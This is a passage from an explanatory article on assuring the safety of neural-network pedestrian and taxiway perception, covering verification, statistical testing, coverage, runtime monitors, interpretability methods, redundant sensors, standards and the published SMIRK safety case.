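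Engineers could instead fix the pixels that show the person and let the background take any value. A solver can examine this region of images too. For the zebra classifier, the solver would immediately find a counterexample with plain asphalt, and the engineers would only have to suspect the background, not the stripes in particular. For a large network, though, it would probably be very hard to prove anything about such a wide region. Some of the permitted backgrounds would also mislead even people, for instance by turning the person into part of a poster.

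Another way is to describe the images by what they show. One set of tasks in the competition uses a neural network that generates a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers, which control the surroundings. The tools have to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly for a range of these five numbers, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 tasks. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If the generator could not produce foggy scenes, the proof would not apply to fog, so engineers would also need evidence that the generator represents real roads.

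### Three million encounters without a failure

Testing requires no region of images around each example, and engineers can apply it to a network of any size. Suppose the detector fails in a fraction *p* of all encounters with pedestrians. The probability that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

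*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To show that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, testers need about three million encounters without a failure. If they allow one failure, they need about 4.7 million. Hoeffding's bound would require nearly two trillion trials for a margin of one in a million, because it doesn't take into account how rare the failures are.

Consecutive camera frames are not independent trials. At 30 frames per second, a camera records three million frames in less than 28 hours, but if the car meets a new pedestrian every 20 seconds, those hours contain only about 5,000 encounters. If none of them produces a failure, they support an upper limit of one failure in 1,700 encounters, 600 times weaker than the limit from three million independent trials. Three million encounters at this rate would take almost two years of continuous driving, and even these may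 not be independent if many involve the same streets, weather or camera. After retraining, the count strictly starts again, because the old results are for a different function.

Gauerhof and her colleagues set a limit of one missed frame in five. They allowed occasional misses because the next component in the car ignores changes that last for a single frame. How well the limit guards against longer misses depends on whether errors are independent from one frame to the next. If the detector had a 20 per cent chance of missing a person in each frame, independently of the other frames, it would miss the person in all 15 frames of a half-second sequence about three times in 100 billion. But if its errors cluster, it can miss 15 consecutive frames out of 75 and still meet the limit.

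Even independent test encounters can leave out situations that the detector will meet in use. To keep their example simple, Gauerhof and her colleagues assumed that people cross the road only at the crossing, and they set no explicit requirement for images of people elsewhere. If a team built both its training set and its test set on this assumption, a detector that relied on zebra stripes could pass three million encounters. The result would be correct for people at crossings but misleading as evidence about pedestrians in general.

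A much smaller test from another source could do better. If one in 1,000 pedestrians on the real roads is away from a crossing, a random sample of 3,000 encounters from those roads has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the detector would fail. But as Poddey and colleagues warned, it is difficult to know that such a sample is representative.

### What coverage counts

Programmers judge how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software partly by code coverage, such as the share of lines that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a trained network because the program is a series of loops that multiply and add, so a single input runs nearly every line, whatever the network has learned.

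*Neuron coverage* is an attempt to adapt code coverage to neural networks. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. In the zebra classifier, one picture of a clearly visible pedestrian on a crossing activates both the stripe cue and the body-shape cue, so that single test achieves full coverage, and the classifier passes it.

Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would reveal the fault, because one of the four combinations has a body shape and no stripes. But 300 neurons again have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, many of which may never occur in a real image.

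For the most critical software, engineers use a stricter rule, *modified condition/decision coverage*, which requires them to show that changing each condition in a decision alone can change the result. If they applied this rule to the zebra classifier, no test could show that body shape affects the classification, since only the stripes do, and the engineers would want to know why. But applying the rule this way depends on somebody having already named the two cues. In a real network, a neuron may respond to a mixture of patterns, and changing its output alone may put the network in a state that no picture could produce.

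Coverage also can't show what is missing from a program or network. The emergency brake with its fixed trigger distance of 17 metres has no line of code for wet roads, so dry-road tests can cover all of its code. Likewise, a network may have no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, and neuron coverage won't show this. Low coverage does show that the tests have left parts of the program or network unused, which is a reason to look for other inputs.

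### Verifying the system around the network

Engineers may not have to prove anything about pictures if they can work out which of the network's mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate and require only that the network avoid the others. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

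TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates from a camera picture how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turned by more than 35 degrees.

In the simplest version of their model, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into turned left, roughly straight and turned right, so the network has nine possible outputs. They first assumed that the network's estimates were always correct and found that the controller kept the aircraft safe. They then dropped this assumption and let the network produce any of the nine outputs at any time.

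An algorithm then worked backwards from the forbidden states and marked every estimate that would lead to one, including estimates after which no network output could keep the aircraft from reaching one. The rest formed the *weakest assumption*, which permits all and only the sequences of estimates that keep the modelled aircraft safe.

This can tolerate a surprising amount of error. Suppose the aircraft is on the right and turned to the right. It has to turn left at once, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do so. One is correct. The other two wrongly place the aircraft in the centre or show it pointing straight ahead, but they still make the controller turn left. The network can therefore be given an explicit requirement based on the consequences of its errors, and an industrial partner has used such requirements to help specify networks.

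The method would also have suited part of the software in the Tempe crash. When an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. An analysis that let the classification change arbitrarily from frame to frame could have exposed this rule without explaining why the classifier was so unstable.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, because the network is complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and all the light and weather conditions. They propose checking the network's estimates during operation instead. Since the aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, they derived a second, stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. A monitor stops the system as soon as an estimate violates this second assumption.

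The monitor does not need the true position. The modelled aircraft starts in the centre and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands alone determine its position. After one turn to the right, for example, the monitor accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left.

With this monitor, a model checker (a program that explores all possible states) confirmed that the modelled aircraft always stays within both limits. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly trained, and for any picture, so nobody has to define what a taxiway looks like. Even when the position was divided more finely, giving 303 possible outputs, the calculation took only 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumption it produced had 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft.

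The drawback is that the monitor stops the aircraft frequently. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure how often the network confused different positions and headings. With the error rates in their published model, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft within the first two estimates is about 8 per cent. They found that a stop becomes almost certain over a long enough journey, although it takes longer with a more accurate network.

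The deductive gap remains in the model of the aircraft. If a wet surface or a gust of wind makes the real aircraft turn less than the modelled one, the monitor will miscalculate the aircraft's position and may accept an estimate that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The guarantee also assumes that stopping is safe, which is reasonable on a taxiway but may not be on a motorway.

The pedestrian detector poses a more basic problem, because a car can estimate its own position from its commands but can't work out from them whether someone is standing in the road. If the detector reports nobody, a monitor that receives only the detector's output can't distinguish a correct report from a miss. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption based on the estimates alone may permit nothing. For a car that must never hit a pedestrian, the only safe rule of this kind would be to treat every road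 as occupied. To let the car drive, engineers need information from outside the detector, such as a second sensor's readings, or evidence about the features its reports depend on.

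## Inspecting features, monitoring assumptions and arguing for safety

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton ask for both: evidence about what the detector has learned, and measures outside the detector that limit the harm when it is wrong. For the deductive gap, they set six validation targets that concern the data and the trained network:

| Validation target | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| The data set is sufficient for the intended functionality | System requirements translated into requirements for the network; the distribution of attributes in the training, validation and test sets; a check for unintended relations between objects |
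| There is little enough overfitting | A record of measures such as dropout and data augmentation |
| There is little enough underfitting | A record of measures such as a minimum amount of training data for each variant of a class |
| Developers understand the essential influences on the function | Feature visualisation, uncertainty calculations, adjusted confidence scores, and an analysis of which features go with errors |
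| The function is sufficiently robust | Tests with shifted, faulty and adversarial inputs; statistical evaluation; an integrity test |
| The learned features are sufficient for the function | An analysis of the features and of their correlation with the detection results |

Three more targets concern later changes, such as changes to the network's parameters or the car's computer. Developers document how they will verify each change.

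Gauerhof, Munk and Burton did not evaluate any of the targets in their 2018 paper, and they called their list of evidence incomplete. They also did not say how much evidence is "sufficient", and wrote that the industry had not yet agreed on how much weight the evidence needs or when a team may stop collecting it.

Much of the evidence consists of records that somebody carried out an activity. Only two items directly address shortcuts. One is the check for unintended relations between objects, which works only if somebody thinks of the relation. The other is the analysis of the learned features, so a lot depends on the last target.

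### When learned features are sufficient

This target combines two claims, that the network has learned features from which it could detect pedestrians wherever the car will drive and that its output depends on those features. The Waterbirds networks satisfied only the first, because they had learned what birds look like but relied on the background.

A correlation between features and detection results cannot distinguish between the two claims. In the zebra example, body shape agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the collected images and stripes agree with it in 95 per cent, so their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.9. Since the cues are independent within each class, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The classifier's report always follows the stripes, so it also has a correlation of 0.72 with body shape. An inspector who documented this figure would probably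 find it reassuring, although body shape never changes the report. An argument based on it would be misleading in Poddey and colleagues' sense of the term.

Changing one cue at a time would show that the report depends on the stripes, but someone has to suspect the stripes first. Inspection methods are meant to suggest which cues to test.

### Saliency maps and concept directions

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how much they influence an output. The simplest kind shows how strongly the class score *s* reacts to a slight change in each pixel *x*ᵢ:

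|∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|

The computer computes these derivatives by backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the score falls.

Suppose a method of the first kind divides the zebra classifier's score between its two cues. For a clearly visible pedestrian on a crossing, stripes add 2.94 and body shape adds 2.20, so the map gives 57 per cent of the colour to the crossing and 43 per cent to the person. Covering parts of the image is more informative. With the stripes covered, the score drops from 5.14 to −0.75 and the detector reports no pedestrian. With the person covered, the score drops to 0.75 and the detector still reports a pedestrian. A viewer who saw only the map could easily conclude that the detector had found the person and was treating the crossing as helpful context.

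*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and five co-authors, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they mostly traced the edges in the picture and did not show what the network had learned.

Concept-based analysis starts from an idea that people can name. To test for stripes, engineers collect images with and without stripes and record the activations *a* (the outputs of the neurons) in one layer of the network. They then train a simple classifier to separate the two groups, which yields a direction *v* in the space of activations that points from "no stripes" to "stripes". The derivative of the pedestrian score in this direction,

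∇*s*(*a*) · *v*

is positive if more "stripes" would raise the score. If it is positive for most images of pedestrians, the network probably treats stripes as evidence of a pedestrian. Unlike a saliency map, this method can also handle a concept with no particular place in the image, such as blur. But somebody has to choose the concept and collect examples of it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

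Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the situation a safety engineer faces, where the shortcut is unknown. They planted artefacts in image datasets and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. They then assessed three kinds of explanation: feature attribution (which includes saliency maps), concept activation, and rankings of the training images by their influence on an answer.

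The methods tested were ineffective when the user did not know about the artefact, especially if it was not visible, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution could also indicate a shortcut in a network that did not use one. An engineer who acted on this false indication might remove a feature the detector needs.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some methods may be effective. It also notes that researchers have no generally agreed way of comparing them. The two results may be compatible, since an explanation can contain statistical traces of a shortcut that a person looking at it would miss. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues give little reason to expect that an engineer with only one pedestrian detector to examine, and no suspicion of a shortcut, would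 find the stripes.

### Removing features and building in body parts

Once engineers have a direction for an unwanted concept, they can remove it from the activations. If *v* has length 1, the corrected activations are

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

The part of the signal that points towards "stripes" is now zero. Removing it does no other damage if the network represents bodies at right angles to stripes. But if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.6, removing it also shrinks the body signal to √(1 − 0.6²), or 80 per cent, of its original size. Networks don't always keep features separate, as Le and colleagues saw in the neurons that stopped responding to a lesion when a coloured patch appeared.

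This kind of repair doesn't reveal which unknown feature the detector relies on. Neither does retraining the last layer, nor the layer that Stojnić and colleagues added to counter camera traces.

One could instead build a network whose features have names from the start. In his dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in 2025, Feifel designed a pedestrian detector that represents each body part with its own vector in activation space. During training, the loss pulls activations from the same part together and pushes those from different parts apart, so that each detection comes with a measure of how closely the image resembles the parts. The detector learned from labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and Feifel reports that it adapted successfully to real streets. He considers the similarities verifiable evidence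 for a safety argument.

This comes closer to the last validation target than a saliency map does, because engineers can write requirements about heads and legs but not about individual weights. But a vector's name does not guarantee what it encodes. If nearly all the feet in the training images stand on zebra stripes, the vector called "foot" may encode stripes as well, and engineers would again need pairs of images to find out. Even a detector that does use body parts could report the statues from the street videos as pedestrians, since they have heads and legs too.

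### What monitors can notice

Because inspection before release will miss some problems, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton also want the car to monitor assumptions while it drives. The monitor compares attributes of the surroundings with those the developers assumed. A discrepancy could mean that the trained function is making errors, or that its training was inadequate for the current environment. For the detector tested on images in which only 1 per cent of pedestrians appeared at dusk, the monitor could count encounters with pedestrians by time of day and warn the manufacturer when the share at dusk reached 5 per cent. The monitor doesn't need access to the network, but someone must first have identified lighting as relevant and recorded it.

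Other monitors look for unusual inputs without a list of assumptions. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for a lidar-based detector, cites a classification of monitors by their warning sign: low confidence, a predicted drop in performance, an inconsistency, or a difference from past experience. Some monitors read the activations inside the network. An early example, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), stores which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each training image the network classified correctly. In operation, it warns if the current pattern differs from every pattern stored for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons.

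In a test on traffic signs, with a tolerance of three neurons, the monitor warned about 4.58 per cent of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54 per cent of those. At these rates, 10,000 signs would produce 458 warnings, about 250 for real errors and 208 false alarms. The monitor is far better at finding errors than picking images at random, but the two percentages don't measure how many errors passed without a warning.

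Gauerhof later co-developed FACER, a framework that also looks for anomalies in a network's activations. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists FACER among many similar proposals.

Monitors of this kind are poorly suited to detecting shortcuts, because a shortcut can fail on an ordinary image. In the zebra example, the classifier misses a pedestrian when the image has a body shape without stripes. This combination occurs in 7 per cent of the training images, made up of 2.25 per cent with pedestrians away from crossings and 4.75 per cent with something else that looks like a body. About two thirds of these images contained no pedestrian, so the classifier was right about them. A monitor that stores patterns from correct answers would therefore have stored this one, and would raise no alarm when the car approached the person on the country road.

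Like neuron coverage, an activation monitor can't reveal an object to which no neuron responds. *GURU* (2026), which reviews how engineers supervise learned components, points out a related weakness in uncertainty estimates. They become less reliable when the data shift, which is when an independent check matters most.

A monitor can catch a detector's shortcut if it gets its information in a different way. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes a monitor for automated valet parking that estimates depth and motion from the images and compares them with the detector's output. When the developers placed an unknown object such as an animal in the scene, the detector usually failed to recognise it because its training data contained nothing like it. The monitor could detect the mismatch without identifying the object, so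 it raised the risk level, and another component stopped the car. The same comparison might catch a pedestrian the detector misses on a country road, provided that the depth estimator does not also rely on familiar scenery.

### Other sensors and more cautious driving

For the same reason, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton suggest diverse redundancy, such as a lidar, a radar or a traditional image-processing program beside the network. Painted stripes hardly affect radar echoes, so radar would not share the network's shortcut. Copies of the same software offer no such protection. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital controls is faults common to every identical copy, and the established defence is diversity of design.

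The benefit of a second sensor depends on when the two fail. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either of them reports someone. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But suppose that all the misses happen in fog, that fog affects 1 per cent of encounters, and that each sensor misses 10 per cent of the people in it. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall. The probability that both miss the same person is now

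0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. To calculate this, engineers must already know that fog is what the failures have in common.

The common cause may also lie in development. If the lidar has its own neural network, and the same people labelled the data for both networks using instructions that left out firefighters, both networks may fail to detect firefighters even though the sensors are physically different. A second sensor compensates much better for errors in the features learned by the camera's network than for errors in a shared specification.

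The rule for combining the sensors matters too. If either sensor can trigger the brake, the car brakes for the false alarms of both. If both must agree, false alarms become rare, but the car misses every pedestrian that either sensor misses. That would be nearly two in 1,000 pedestrians if the misses were independent.

Cautious operating modes make this choice easier, because slowing down for a false alarm is less dangerous than emergency braking. If the car slowed down whenever the zebra classifier's score was above 0.3, it would do so for the 90 per cent of people on a country road whose body shape the classifier detects. It would also slow down for 10 per cent of the images without a pedestrian.

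This works only because body shape still contributes to the score. The classifier whose random starting weights led it to rely more on stripes gave a person away from a crossing a score of only 0.18, so a car using it would drive on at full speed. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton also suggest lowering the confidence for small objects, at high speed or in poor light, and suspending classification when the contrast is very low. These rules help with influences that engineers know about, but they may not help with the person on the country road, who could be large, close and well lit.

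### Guidance for the safety case

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to give engineers a way of combining all this evidence. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, but has to review it after a few years. ISO/PAS 8800 adds to the standards on functional safety and safety of the intended functionality. Developers are to derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage each data set through its own life cycle, and support their claims with an assurance argument that they maintain after release.

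*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of what a safety argument has to cover. The four Bosch engineers who wrote it describe 14 sources of functional insufficiency in neural networks, and say that an earlier version of their list had influenced work on ISO/PAS 8800. They sort the sources into four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its evaluation. They consider only the data and the network characteristics specific to deep learning.

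Abrecht and colleagues, like Poddey and colleagues, hold that nobody can describe the conditions of use completely. When electric scooters appeared, for instance, many data sets did not contain them, and a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. They recommend recording in varied real conditions, since such recordings contain details that nobody thought to specify, which test tracks and synthetic images are less likely to include.

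AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives more detailed instructions. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published version 1.1 in 2021. Its process has six stages, from defining the component's role to integrating the trained model into the whole system, and each stage ends with an argument for the safety case. Developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements, keep a separate set of data that has not influenced training, and document the errors they expect in operation so the rest of the system can respond to them.

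### A published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK and publishes the whole safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its conditions of use are very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

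When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. This anomaly detector is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unusual. A few hand-written rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes all these checks.

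The anomaly detector can therefore prevent unnecessary braking, but it cannot make SMIRK brake for a pedestrian the first network has missed. Borg and colleagues had judged unnecessary braking nearly impossible for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses. The design is reasonable for a system that only assists a driver, but it depends on the driver watching the road, an assumption that failed in Tempe.

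The simulator offered eight human figures. Three of them appeared in the development data, two in an internal test and three in the final verification, which engineers from another company carried out. The final verification set contained 208,884 images. Three of the results matter most here:

| Requirement | Limit | First network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
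| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK exceeds the limit on false positives. With it, false positives fall well below the limit, but misses within 50 metres rise from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. For sequences of frames, this is true only under the 3 per cent limit used in the results. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences have no more than one miss. SMIRK with the anomaly detector fails that requirement, so neither version meets every written requirement.

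Over all distances, the anomaly detector added 13 misses for women, 203 for children and 2,546 for men. The only man in the verification set was a construction worker. The first network recognised him almost every time, but the anomaly detector then rejected him in nearly 4 per cent of the images, probably because his work clothes looked unlike those of the three figures in the training data. This is normal behaviour for a monitor of unusual inputs. But SMIRK treats an unusual input as a reason not to brake, and never accepts an object again after rejecting it once, so a person in unfamiliar clothes gets less protection. A car that slowed down for anomalies would handle the same warning more safely, but it would also slow down for traffic cones.

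The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent hides this pattern, just as an overall rate could hide the missed firefighters. People outside the project could notice it only because Borg and colleagues published separate figures for men, women and children. They also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the moving car.

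The first network also appears to have learned a shortcut. In the simulator, the only objects on or near the road are those a programmer puts there. If all the objects in the training images are pedestrians, a network can find every pedestrian in those images by detecting any object. Borg and colleagues found that the network could not distinguish people from simple geometric shapes until they added images of cylinders to the training data. Even then it classified some cones and pyramids as pedestrians, which was the main reason SMIRK needed the anomaly detector. These shapes are a poor substitute for the poles, trees and statues of a real street, and Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such counterexamples for a simulator is still an open question.

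The safety case meets the 2018 paper's targets for data and testing more fully than its target for learned features. The published tests count correct and incorrect detections, and SMIRK's networks produce no explanations of their outputs. The tests are also limited in variety, since the more than 200,000 images cover many distances and walking directions but show only three people. Borg and colleagues argue that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions, and expect the work on data and deployment to change most for a real car. Their main achievement may be an argument that outsiders can check. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, still uses SMIRK as its example of a safety case combined with a monitor.

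### Causal models and repeated review

The same review describes a trend towards continuous recertification, in which developers update the safety argument and its evidence along with the deployed system. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous systems remain more uncertain than those for conventional ones. They propose moving in this direction by combining several extensions of existing methods, including causal models of the conditions of use and repeated review of the argument.

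In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues (2026) develop world models based on structural causal models, which have an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Engineers can set one variable by hand, leave the other equations as they are, and calculate what follows. The world models represent conditions in the surroundings and inside the system, along with probabilities and fixed rules, in a form that a computer can check. Zou and colleagues use examples from automated driving to show how engineers could analyse hazards and derive safety requirements from such a model.

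The zebra example shows what a causal model could add. In the collection, the place of recording is a common cause of stripes and pedestrians, and stripes do not cause pedestrians. If an engineer sets "stripes" to "absent" in the model and keeps the pedestrian, the classifier's detection rate drops from 95 per cent to zero. The model also predicts that if 30 per cent of the pedestrians in a new town are in front of stripes, the classifier will detect 30 per cent of the pedestrians there. The engineer now knows to monitor how many people cross away from zebra crossings, which inspecting individual images would not have suggested.

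This works only if somebody has discovered that stripes influence the classifier and the model includes that influence. Engineers would get no warning from it about a camera trace that nobody had included. The model is also a simplified description of the world, so it can have its own deductive gap, which is a good reason for the repeated review. When a monitor or an accident reveals a missing cause, engineers can add it to the model and trace which requirements and evidence depended on its absence.

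Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti expect the combined measures to only partly reduce the gaps in assurance. Zou and colleagues likewise assume that the learned components will still have insufficiencies when the car goes on the road, so they intend their models to support monitoring in operation.
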